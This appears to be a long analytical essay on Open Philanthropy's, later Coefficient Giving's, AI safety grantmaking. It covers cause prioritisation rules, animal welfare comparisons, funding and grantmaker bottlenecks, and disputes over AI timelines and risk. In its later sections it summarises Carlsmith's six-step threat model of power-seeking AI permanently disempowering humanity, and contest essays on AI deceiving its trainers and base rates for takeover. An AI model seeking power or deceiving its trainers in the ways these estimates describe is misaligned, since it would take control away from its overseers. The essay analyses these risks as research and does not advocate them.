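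| Rule | 40% credence in the future-minded theory, AI work 5 times as good on it | 40% credence, AI work 1,000 times as good | 1% credence, AI work 1,000 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | All to nets | All to AI risk | All to AI risk |
| Equalise the variance, then average | All to nets | All to nets | All to nets |
| Nash bargaining, if each negotiator expects failure to send all the money to the other cause | 60% nets, 40% AI risk | 60% nets, 40% AI risk | 99% nets, 1% AI risk |
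| Property rights | 60% nets, 40% AI risk | 60% nets, 40% AI risk | 99% nets, 1% AI risk |

Open Philanthropy's buckets most resemble the last two rows. But Karnofsky also wanted to give a worldview more money when more was at stake under it, and the stakes don't affect the shares in either row. He was combining a rule that assumes a common unit with rules designed to work without one. That may be sensible for someone who can't tell whether the unit exists, but none of these theories determines how much weight each rule should get.

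### Fixed budgets and missed trades

A funder can divide its money in a way that is wasteful under every worldview, and recognizing this doesn't require a common unit for comparing worldviews. NunoSempere considered a funder that gives each cause a fixed amount every year, regardless of the opportunities available.

Suppose one bucket pays for global health and another for AI safety. In the first year, the last $1 million in the health bucket saves 200 lives, while another $1 million for AI would cut the risk of extinction by 40 millionths of a percentage point. In the second year a cheap new vaccine appears, so another $1 million for health would save 400 lives, while the last $1 million for AI cuts the risk by only 20 millionths. The funder could move $1 million to AI in the first year and $1 million back in the second:

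| | Year 1: $1 million moves from health to AI | Year 2: $1 million moves from AI to health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by health grants | −200 | +400 | +200 |
| Cut in extinction risk, in millionths of a percentage point | +40 | −20 | +20 |

By keeping the budgets fixed, the funder acts as if a millionth of a point were worth less than 5 lives in the first year and more than 20 in the second. It would do better by both worldviews' standards if it used any single value between 5 and 20 lives in both years.

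One reply is that the buckets could trade with each other. Karnofsky's 2018 plan allowed for deals between worldviews, and the owners in Lloyd's proposal can make contracts about future decisions. NunoSempere accepted that trading could solve the problem but considered it a hack. The exchange rate would depend on arbitrary factors, such as which worldview's hypothetical negotiator was more stubborn.

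Open Philanthropy had a simpler defence against this example. Its buckets were shares of capital rather than fixed yearly sums, so it could save money in each bucket for a better year or spend it early. If it holds back $1 million from the health bucket in the first year and brings forward $1 million of the AI bucket's second-year spending, the result is the same as in the table, and no money passes between the buckets. Trades would still help when one cause proved permanently more promising than anyone had expected. Open Philanthropy would also have missed some gains because it preferred stable budgets.

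Finding the gains requires estimates, many of which NunoSempere acknowledged did not exist. He thought methods for estimating the value of grants were fairly advanced in global health, new in animal welfare and very rudimentary for the long-term future. He recommended paying for better methods, which he estimated would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a funder with billions to give away. His objection is therefore a good argument for research and flexible budgets, but it gives no reason to expect that AI would get most of the money.

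### The same argument for hens

The case for concentrating money on the best cause leaves open which cause is best. Ariel Simnegar (November 2023) used it to argue for animal welfare in *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*. Simnegar proposed no change to longtermist funding, but argued that animal welfare was by far the best of the causes that help people and animals in the near term.

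Open Philanthropy had paid for much of the evidence. In 2021 it gave the research group Rethink Priorities $315,500 to study how much weight different animals deserve, partly to inform Open Philanthropy's own choices between causes. Using the resulting weights, Simnegar estimated that the average cage-free campaign was around 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. If the next campaign were a tenth as cost-effective as the average one, it would still be around 100 times as cost-effective as the charities. Yet animals had received an average of 17% of Open Philanthropy's near-termist funding each year.

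Simnegar argued that ordinary doubts could not cancel a thousandfold advantage for animal welfare. Believing that pleasure and pain make up only 1% of what matters in a human life would not be enough, nor would believing that a human's welfare counts 100 times as much as an equal amount of a hen's. Simnegar wanted the animal budget to grow over several years until it approached a majority of near-termist giving, because a sudden increase would use up the best opportunities.

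In the post, Simnegar also compared funding for animals with funding for AI. Open Philanthropy had given AI a majority of its longtermist funding in 2017, 2019 and 2021, although thoughtful people disagreed about whether AI was dangerous. Since controversy had not prevented that concentration of funding, Simnegar saw no reason why it should prevent one for animals.

Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing grantmaking, replied that her team estimated the gap to be within one order of magnitude, not three. The team used lower weights than Rethink Priorities', based partly on earlier work by Muehlhauser, and assumed a narrower range between the best and worst lives a chicken can have. It also thought the next campaign would be about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis behind Simnegar's figure. The estimate of 200 hens per dollar, which Karnofsky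 had used in 2016, came from a few early American campaigns, and funders had since taken many of the strongest opportunities.

Oehlsen considered a tenfold gap well within the margin of error. She said that grants for people and grants for animals each had their own standard, and that her colleagues were unsure whether they should try to equalise returns between the two at all. If they became confident that they should, and the differences were large, she expected the budgets to change gradually. She declined to publish the weights because the team was so uncertain about them.

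Her reply greatly weakens the claim of a thousandfold advantage, but it doesn't explain the 83/17 budget split. If nobody can tell which work does more good, that uncertainty doesn't justify giving one side five times as much as the other. The split has to rest on worldview diversification or some other judgement.

Carl Shulman, speaking for himself, gave a different reason for distrusting Rethink Priorities' numbers, and it raises the problem of units again. Pleasure and pain may alter millions of times as many computations in an elephant's brain as in a fruit fly's. Suppose the ratio is a million, and there is a 1% chance that moral weight is proportional to the number of computations altered and a 99% chance that the two animals count equally. If a fly's value is fixed at 1, the elephant is worth about 10,000 flies on average. If the elephant's value is fixed at 1, the fly is worth about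 0.99 of an elephant on average.

Shulman thought that Rethink Priorities had in effect fixed the value of a human and measured other animals against it, which almost guaranteed a high value for small animals. He argued that the same method would lead people to favour thermostats over insects, and electrons over thermostats. The researchers answered that they had considered the two envelopes problem and still thought their approach worth developing. They said that more neurons might mean more intense pain, but that an intelligent animal might need intense pain less because it has other ways of learning to avoid harm. They promised to think further about the method. Shulman still favoured animal work over Open Philanthropy's other near-termist grants at the margin, because so few other funders supported it.

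Simnegar's figures pose a problem for anyone who wants to put AI first for the sake of people alive today. Lifland roughly estimated that saving a life costs $375 through AI work and $4,500 through global health. If helping hens is 1,000 times as cost-effective as global health, it does the equivalent of saving a human life for $4.50, which makes it about 80 times as cost-effective as AI work. At 100 times, the equivalent cost is $45, still far less than for AI work. At ten times, the upper end of Oehlsen's range, it is $450, and AI work is slightly more cost-effective. These numbers come from different people and rely heavily on guesses, but critics who trust such calculations to rank AI above malaria nets have to explain why they should not also use them to rank hens above AI.

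The critic could answer by giving hens very little weight or by counting future generations, which would put AI grants far ahead if they can reduce the risk of extinction even slightly. Both answers rely on a contested judgement about whose lives count and by how much, and the critic has to choose a unit of value before averaging over uncertainty about that judgement.

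## Whether AI safety could have used more money sooner

In 2016, Karnofsky thought a cause like AI risk could make good use of tens of millions of dollars a year for about a decade, and that ten times as much would do only about twice the good. Open Philanthropy then gave roughly the amount he had described, around $50 million a year based on the outside tally of $336 million between 2017 and about 2023. It never tried giving ten times as much, so its spending in those years can't show whether he was right.

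The main test of whether AI safety could use much more money began in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about 20 times the early average. If Karnofsky's rule still held, the last of those dollars would do about an eighth as much good as the last dollar did in the early years. The increase makes sense only if the field has changed, the danger now looks more pressing, or the donors have so much more money that they will accept weaker grants.

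A field may be unable to use more money because researchers don't know what work would help, too few people can do it, organisations can't grow, or the funder has too few staff to judge proposals. Money does little to fix a shortage of ideas, but it can pay for training, higher salaries and more grantmakers.

### A slow 2024

Open Philanthropy committed $46 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that this pace was "too slow" and that the organisation was now trying to catch up. He said the two main reasons for the slow pace were that it had struggled to hire qualified senior people and had been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants.

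Ajeya Cotra managed the technical grants until 2024, when she decided to concentrate on tracking what AI systems could do. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outsider with technical experience to replace her, found nobody, and late in the year gave the job to Peter Favaloro, an existing employee. A forum user had guessed that the organisation had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for the whole subject. Favaloro replied that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back for a year or two, but that when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

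His observation is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, but weaker evidence than it looks, because people seldom write detailed plans for money they don't expect to get, and the largest funder in the field had hardly anyone to read them.

The disappointing early grants are better evidence that more money would have been wasted. Berger's explanation is that AI models had since become capable enough for researchers to look for dangers they had previously only predicted, such as a model exploiting the limits of human oversight, and to test remedies. He thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice how much this raised the value of technical work. On his account the mistake was recent, and he did not say that the organisation should have spent far more in 2018.

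Weak models don't explain every delay. Berger also thought Open Philanthropy had probably been too slow to hire staff for information security, which includes stopping thieves from copying a company's AI models. The organisation had recognised early that this work mattered, but in recent years nobody on the staff had clearly been in charge of it.

### The 2025 call for proposals

Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for technical safety grants in 21 areas, starting with a 300-word expression of interest. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says that many AI researchers and developers had come to expect human-level AI within a decade. Open Philanthropy planned to award about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. It described the call as "partly an experiment to understand the demand for funding".

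Demand for funding was high, and the call helped raise technical safety grants to $157 million for the year, spread over more than 200 grants averaging less than $800,000. Berger wrote in his 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving that by early 2025 technical progress was limited mainly by funding and talent, whereas earlier it had been limited by a shortage of useful lines of research.

This is an awkward admission for a funder with billions in reserve. Training a new researcher usually takes more than a year, so many of the people who won grants in 2025 could probably have done similar work in 2024. Some may have been doing it already with other money. Still, a more than threefold rise in one year is hard to reconcile with the idea that Open Philanthropy had been spending all the field could use.

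UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round of a programme for alignment research. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and announced 60 grantees, with £27 million available in total. The figures don't show how many of the applications that missed the shortlist would have been worth funding with a larger budget.

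### MATS

Berger's favourite example of an organisation that supplies trained people is MATS, a programme in which experienced researchers mentor newcomers to AI safety. He traces it to a $250,000 grant in 2019, when it was a side project of some students connected with a Stanford group on existential risk. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it had no permanent full-time staff. It now runs cohorts of around 100 scholars several times a year, admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

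The original grant had a broader purpose. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* records that it supported student education about global catastrophic risks. Two fellows at a Stanford research centre, who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction", planned to use it for student research and a speaker series. Nobody could have given MATS $25 million in 2019, because the programme did not exist yet. Even in June 2024, the two grants in Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* totalled only $3.4 million.

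The need for mentors also slows growth, because money can't quickly produce experienced ones. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, has written that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. He described organisations that struggled to expand even when they had extra cash.

Kidd also supplies evidence for the critics. When MATS was admitting about 15% of applicants, he wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who could not find better options. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, scholars reported that mentorship and finding collaborators had become smaller obstacles to their careers during the programme, while funding had become a larger one. This was a little over a year after FTX collapsed. People about to leave a programme naturally worry about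 money, but at least some of these scholars seem to have been trained and short of funds just as Open Philanthropy was spending too slowly.

An early start could have mattered more than a large budget. Suppose a field can at best double its trained researchers every two years. If it starts two years sooner, it will have twice as many at any later date. Ten more grants the size of the one to Stanford would have cost $2.5 million, less than MIRI received in 2017. Most might have failed, and finding them would have taken more staff than Open Philanthropy had assigned to the work. But critics need to show only that more small bets were available in 2019 and that some would have grown as MATS did, not that the field could have spent $1 billion that year.

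### Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, an organisation barely a month old. Resolution was founded in June 2026 and announced the money in the week of 10 July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant equals nearly half of the AI safety total in the outside tally for 2017 to about 2023.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. So even in 2026 the funder was not sure that one of the best-connected new groups in the field could use all the money. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

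Resolution wants to find mathematical and other rigorous grounds for trusting advanced AI systems, and to use existing AI systems to speed up the work. It says existing systems have only now become good enough to make real progress on theory. If so, nobody could have funded the same project in 2018. Resolution can also spend money on computing power without first training more people, which a small group of theorists could not have done to the same extent in 2017.

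However, Resolution also thinks that safety research outside the companies has long suffered from having much less capital than the companies have. Its founders were already established in the field. According to Resolution's launch announcement, Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Daniel Murfet had given up a tenured academic post to work on alignment. Several others came from the institute's alignment team or from Timaeus, a smaller research group. Moving such people into one large organisation may make them more productive, but the gain is smaller than if the grant had created a whole team of new researchers.

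Resolution says it pays well above what non-profits and universities usually offer, though it can't match the equity AI companies give their staff. Berger wrote in his 2026 letter that some people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at those companies. A talent shortage is partly a shortage of people willing to work for the pay offered, so funders could not know how much of it money would fix until they had tried paying more.

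### Money waiting for grantmakers

By 2026 the organisation was saying that limited staff capacity constrained its AI giving. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigated AI safety grants full-time. In his two and a half years as one of them at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals rejected or delayed, mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly. The AI governance team stopped taking open applications partly to free its staff to create new organisations.

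Delay can stop a project from starting. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving recalls two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thinks a slower decision would probably have meant no grant. Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder, so 80,000 Hours has a stake in the subject.

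In May 2026, Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that each new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. He said that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He could name five organisations, including MATS, that could each use another $10 million well by what he took to be Coefficient Giving's standards. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to assess grants and moves millions of dollars with their help. He reasoned that if that works, Coefficient Giving could do it too.

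Muehlhauser answered that some groups wanted money from other donors to avoid depending on one, and some could use more money well but not well enough to meet his team's standard. Others had received a grant recently or were waiting for someone to assess them. More staff would not help the first two kinds of group. But the groups waiting to be assessed faced the sort of delay that critics complain about, and their wait would have been shorter if Open Philanthropy had hired earlier.

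Whether it could have done so is less clear. Muehlhauser said his team had hired four people who were just out of university or still finishing, and that all four moved a great deal of money within 18 months. That suggests plenty of people could learn the job. But he also said he could take on only a limited number of junior hires without more experienced managers, and that hiring rounds often ended with fewer recruits than planned.

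Karnofsky's view in 2016 that a cause rarely needed more than one full-time specialist now looks badly wrong for AI. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that staff time was the main thing preventing it from doing more. It had also cut steps from its approval process, so a typical grant now needed the active agreement of only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Open Philanthropy could have tried making faster decisions years earlier, whatever the state of AI, though those decisions would have been somewhat less careful.

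### The search for founders

*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruiting post by the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. The gaps include ways to verify that countries are keeping to an AI treaty, and better systems for reporting AI incidents. Staff had sometimes designed a project and then looked for someone to run it. The team thought this had gone well, but it took far more time than assessing an application.

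In September 2026, Coefficient Giving began doing this on a larger scale. Its *Project Tailwind* calls for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives and says that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". The organisation is employing scouts, paying for successful referrals and arranging pitch days. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it offers $200,000 to $2 million to someone testing an idea, $2 million to $20 million to a team launching an organisation, and up to $200 million or more for the largest plans. Applicants for the smallest grants don't need to have set up an organisation, and founders can pay competitive salaries.

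Coefficient Giving says this is its first call for founders and it doesn't know how much interest to expect. Critics can fairly ask why it made AI grants for 11 years before issuing one, since it had already headhunted founders. In Project Tailwind's favour, far more people with experience building technology companies take AI risk seriously now than in 2016, and a call then might have reached very few of them.

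Coefficient Giving now argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar given today is worth more than one given in two years. The same was true in 2018. A funder that expected AI to become important could have built up more training programmes and groups before it knew exactly what research they should do. The defence is that Open Philanthropy did build some of them, including MATS, and couldn't speed up the growth of mentors and managers. The evidence from 2023 onwards favours the critics, because by then some trained people lacked funding and some good proposals had no one to review them. For earlier years, the public evidence fits both accounts.

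### Did keeping many causes open help?

AI is the clearest test so far of Karnofsky's argument that working in many causes would leave the staff ready to expand any of them. Open Philanthropy had been making AI grants since 2015, so in 2025 it already had contacts, specialists and grantees with long track records, and could expand faster than a funder starting from nothing.

Some managers came from other causes. Emily Oehlsen had overseen more than $900 million of giving to global health, farm animals and other near-termist causes. She took over biosecurity in mid-2024 and AI in March 2025, and has led the expansion of both. Her move is good evidence that general skill in running grants can transfer between causes.

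But the organisation did not expand "quickly", as Karnofsky had hoped it would. ChatGPT made AI progress obvious to the public in late 2022, but technical safety giving did not rise sharply until 2025. Open Philanthropy had kept the option of spending more on AI, but it did not have enough technical grantmakers to use it. A funder that had concentrated on AI from the beginning would have had more technical grantmakers by 2025.

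The organisation has also misjudged how fast it could expand. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but two months later Muehlhauser expected around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone. This is a reason to distrust confident claims that the field could take no more money, though nobody yet knows how well the grantees will spend it.

### Evidence that would decide it

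Open Philanthropy's old files probably hold the best evidence about the early years. Someone could track what happened to the applicants whose AI proposals it rejected between 2016 and 2022. If many of them left the field and did impressive work elsewhere, more money might well have kept them in it. If they found other funders, the rejections did little harm. 80,000 Hours warns that some proposals go unfunded for good reasons, so the fairest comparison would be between applicants who barely succeeded and those who barely missed out.

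The UK institute could similarly compare its 60 grantees with the shortlisted applicants it left out. MATS could go further by choosing at random among qualified applicants, an experiment Kidd has discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum. He imagined learning from it after 6 to 18 months. But he has also warned that papers, jobs and other early results may be misleading, because what matters is whether the work lowers existential risk, which nobody can observe directly.

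Outside experts could test whether returns fall as steeply as Karnofsky thought by judging the results of the 2025 technical grants without knowing which ones staff had considered strongest. If the fifth that staff had ranked lowest achieved nearly as much per dollar as the rest, Open Philanthropy had spent too little in previous years. If that fifth achieved almost nothing, the amount spent in 2024 may have been closer to right than Berger believes.

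Resolution's hiring and the response to Project Tailwind will provide some answers sooner. If Resolution earns the conditional $52 million by recruiting people who were not already working on AI safety, money can evidently enlarge the field. If it mostly hires from the UK institute and other safety groups, much of the grant will have paid for moving existing researchers between organizations.

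## Whether Open Philanthropy misjudged the timing and danger of AI

A funder that expects dangerous AI in 2060 will spend more slowly than one that expects it in 2030, even if both care equally about the future. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) charged that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists generally, especially those at Oxford, had overestimated how long powerful AI would take to arrive and underestimated its danger. He thought that they had reached these beliefs by bad reasoning, that the beliefs had controlled the funding, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

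He had been telling people this in private and felt guilty that nobody had had a chance to refute it, so in December 2025 he posted it and asked for contrary evidence. The evidence had to show that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people who expected AI within 30 years, or who put the chance of utter ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding or had the organisation's reputation behind them. Showing that such people worked there and argued with their colleagues would not be enough.

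He also did not think that publicly conceding a 10% chance of powerful AI by 2036 excused Open Philanthropy. He imagined a steamship that has struck an iceberg. One passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats, and a man in a more expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week.

Yudkowsky excluded everything after ChatGPT because by then people could believe in short AI timelines without losing status. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had adopted whatever opinions would draw the least contempt from the people whose approval it cared about. If so, its later change of mind shows only that those people's attitudes had changed.

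His main evidence was two reports by Open Philanthropy researchers, Ajeya Cotra's on timelines and Joe Carlsmith's on risk. He also recalled staff telling him in person that the reports represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on views like these. The reports date from 2020 and 2021, so they can't have influenced the 2017 grants to MIRI and OpenAI, though the beliefs they express may be older.

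### How Cotra reached 2050

Cotra tried to estimate when someone would be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI. She defined transformative AI as software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year. Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Nobody knew how much computation such a system would need, so Cotra used biology to make several guesses, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10^23 FLOPs.

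| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Typical requirement with 2020 methods, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds | 10^31 |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to weeks | 3 × 10^34 |
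| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting years | 10^38 |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 |

She weighted the anchors by plausibility. She then assumed that better algorithms would halve each requirement every two to three and a half years, and that companies could buy more computation every year as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was the weighted chance that companies could afford the required computation by then.

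Yudkowsky replied in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, that the method could not work. He argued that engineers don't build things the way evolution does, so the computation used by brains or evolution is a poor guide to how much an AI will need. He also expected researchers to discover new approaches that no steady rate of algorithmic improvement would capture, and compared this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but many people could by 1920. He gave no date of his own, but told Cotra that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

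Karnofsky (2021) had already defended a more modest use of the model in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised but still found the method very useful. Yudkowsky did not accept this defence because he thought a model with false premises couldn't bound anything. He wrote in 2025 that he would probably not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled the estimate as obviously wrong but perhaps worth building on.

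### Where the twenty years went

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, examined why Cotra's date now looked about 20 years too late. Much of her model had held up. AI had improved mainly through more computation, as she assumed, and she had come close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year. It improved by about 200% a year, so the computation needed for a given result halved roughly every eight months.

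Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Her main source was a single study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match an older system halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time because she thought progress toward a transformative system would be harder than progress on a narrow benchmark, but even 16 months would have been twice too long.

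Cotra and a later Open Philanthropy model had expected effective computation (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently it is used) to grow 3.6-fold a year overall, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase, about the distance between GPT-3 and the middle of Cotra's anchors, would take 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Cotra's calculation was more complicated because she expected spending growth to slow eventually, but the example shows how one wrong number could move the answer by a decade or more.

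Alexander's account is only partly favourable to Yudkowsky. Alexander says that the new approach Yudkowsky anticipated has not arrived, and that the strange biological anchors did little harm because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. But he thinks Yudkowsky was basically right that AI would come early either way, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find better ones first.

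Cotra's model also gave very different answers depending on its inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, went through her spreadsheet, replaced the inputs he disagreed with and got a median of about 2030. He regards his work as building on hers. Yudkowsky thinks a method that can produce either 2030 or 2050 makes whatever the user already believed look rigorous. Kokotajlo answered that the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to them. The wide range of answers was a reason for a funder to plan for 2030 as well as 2050. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now favour.

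### Carlsmith's 5%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the argument into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
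- Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the systems that people deploy do seek power, with high-impact results (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
- The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%.

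Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split an event into many steps tend to give each step a moderate probability, and the product of six moderate probabilities is small however likely the event is. They also forget that if the early steps happen, the world is probably one in which the later steps are likely too. GiveWell had made the opposite complaint about Hanson's ten-step case for cryonics, which it thought made an unlikely outcome look too likely. Both complaints can be right, because small errors compound over a long chain in either direction. If Carlsmith had put 60% instead of 40% on the third and fifth steps, his final estimate would have been nearly 12%.

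He raised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022, and Cotra moved her median to 2040 the same year. Both revisions came before ChatGPT and brought the estimates closer to Yudkowsky's views, which is hard to reconcile with his idea that only a change in public mood could move the organisation. One commenter asked whether a group that corrects itself substantially within two years can be hopelessly broken.

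### The essay contest

In the discussion of his post, Yudkowsky also cited Open Philanthropy's contest for essays that challenged its views. He said the organization had predictably given all the money to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk.

Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked for essays that would influence the organisation's views on either of two probabilities. One was the chance of human-level AI by 2043, and the other was the chance that such AI would lead to catastrophe. The contest drew 135 entries, and Open Philanthropy divided $225,000 between six winners, at the rates given by Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*:

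| Winner | Prize | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Low interest rates suggest that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
| David Wheaton | $37,500 | AI that deceives its trainers about its goals is less than 1% likely by default |
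| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparable past events give a base rate for an AI takeover |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Uncertainty about each step of the argument makes a low-risk world more likely than the average estimate suggests |

Yudkowsky's description of the results is accurate. A separate $75,000 prize also went to work that suggested less concern about AI than Open Philanthropy's staff had. The Forecasting Research Institute won it for its write-up of a tournament in which expert forecasters were less worried than the staff.

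It is less clear what the results reveal about Open Philanthropy. Schukraft told worried readers that the judges had wanted the best challenges to their own views, so it was no surprise that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. He added that the essays had not changed the judges' views much. But people who thought the danger was greater than Open Philanthropy did could also have challenged its views. If equally good essays had come from both sides, the chance of all six prizes going to the sceptics would have been one in 64. Nobody has published a count of how many of the 135 entries took each side, and people who already believed in the danger may have had less reason to write.

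The contest also fails Yudkowsky's test of timing, because it began in March 2023, after ChatGPT's release. One commenter said that Open Philanthropy would not have run it if FTX had not started a similar contest and then collapsed.

### What people close to the grants replied

The most useful replies are in the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre funded by Open Philanthropy, accepted much of Yudkowsky's description there. He wrote that if one had to ascribe a single view to the organisation around 2020, it would be a median AI timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of utter ruin. But he thought these beliefs had made little difference to its technical grants, because people usually plan for early and dangerous AI, whatever they think most likely, since those are the cases they can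 do most about.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, made the same argument more strongly. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than the figures Yudkowsky objected to. Many staff held such views, and he had thought Carlsmith's low estimate silly when it came out. He pointed to a 2016 post in which Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and said this belief was important to how highly he planned to prioritise the cause. Redwood is one of Open Philanthropy's largest AI grantees, so Shlegeris is well informed but has a conflict of interest.

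Shlegeris's example also supports Yudkowsky's argument. If a 10% chance of AI by 2036 justified a certain priority, a 40% chance would have justified a higher one. A funder that plans for early AI can avoid choosing the wrong projects, but it still needs the probability to decide how much to spend on them.

Yudkowsky also objected that if a funder tells researchers it doubts the danger but will pay for some papers just in case, it will get papers that do more harm than good. It will attract people who share its doubts, and the rest will learn what it wants to hear. But Shah recalled once asking someone from Open Philanthropy for their opinion on a question, and they refused to give it because they didn't want grantees to adapt their views to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating, and he allowed that researchers might have conformed anyway.

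Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, responded on his own behalf. In November 2021 he had put the probability of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He now thinks it more likely than not by about 2031, and he accepts that his earlier figures may count as bad timelines, depending on how foreseeable the change was. Yudkowsky was therefore right about Karnofsky's timelines, as Karnofsky's median was even later than Cotra's. Yudkowsky had recalled that when the leadership disagreed with Cotra, they usually expected transformative AI later than she did.

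Yudkowsky was mostly wrong about Karnofsky's view of the risk. In August 2022, Karnofsky had written that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the odds of an AI takeover were below 10% or above 90%, and he confirmed in the thread that this had been roughly his view for most of the period. Karnofsky oversaw the AI funding, and the bottom of his range was the figure that Yudkowsky treats as the organisation's ceiling. Yudkowsky thought such a range was no help to people on a sinking ship. That objection concerns how Karnofsky spoke in public and doesn't change the evidence about who controlled the grants.

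Karnofsky also denied that a bad forecast proves a bad decision. A trader can trade a stock well without knowing its exact future price. Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years left. He thought Open Philanthropy would often have done worse by following the people with the shortest timelines, because many of them wanted more alignment research and less policy work, and some wanted to spend money almost for its own sake.

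### Shorter timelines inside the circle

Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. He published his report about two months after ChatGPT, but a commenter who had done much of the engineering for it wrote that the basic model and argument were already in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson spent the following year adding features and answering reviewers, and a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT. This account counts against any suspicion that the organisation held the report back until short timelines became respectable.

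This is good evidence against suppression, but it does not meet the rest of Yudkowsky's test, because nobody in the thread showed that anyone had used Davidson's model to direct money before ChatGPT.

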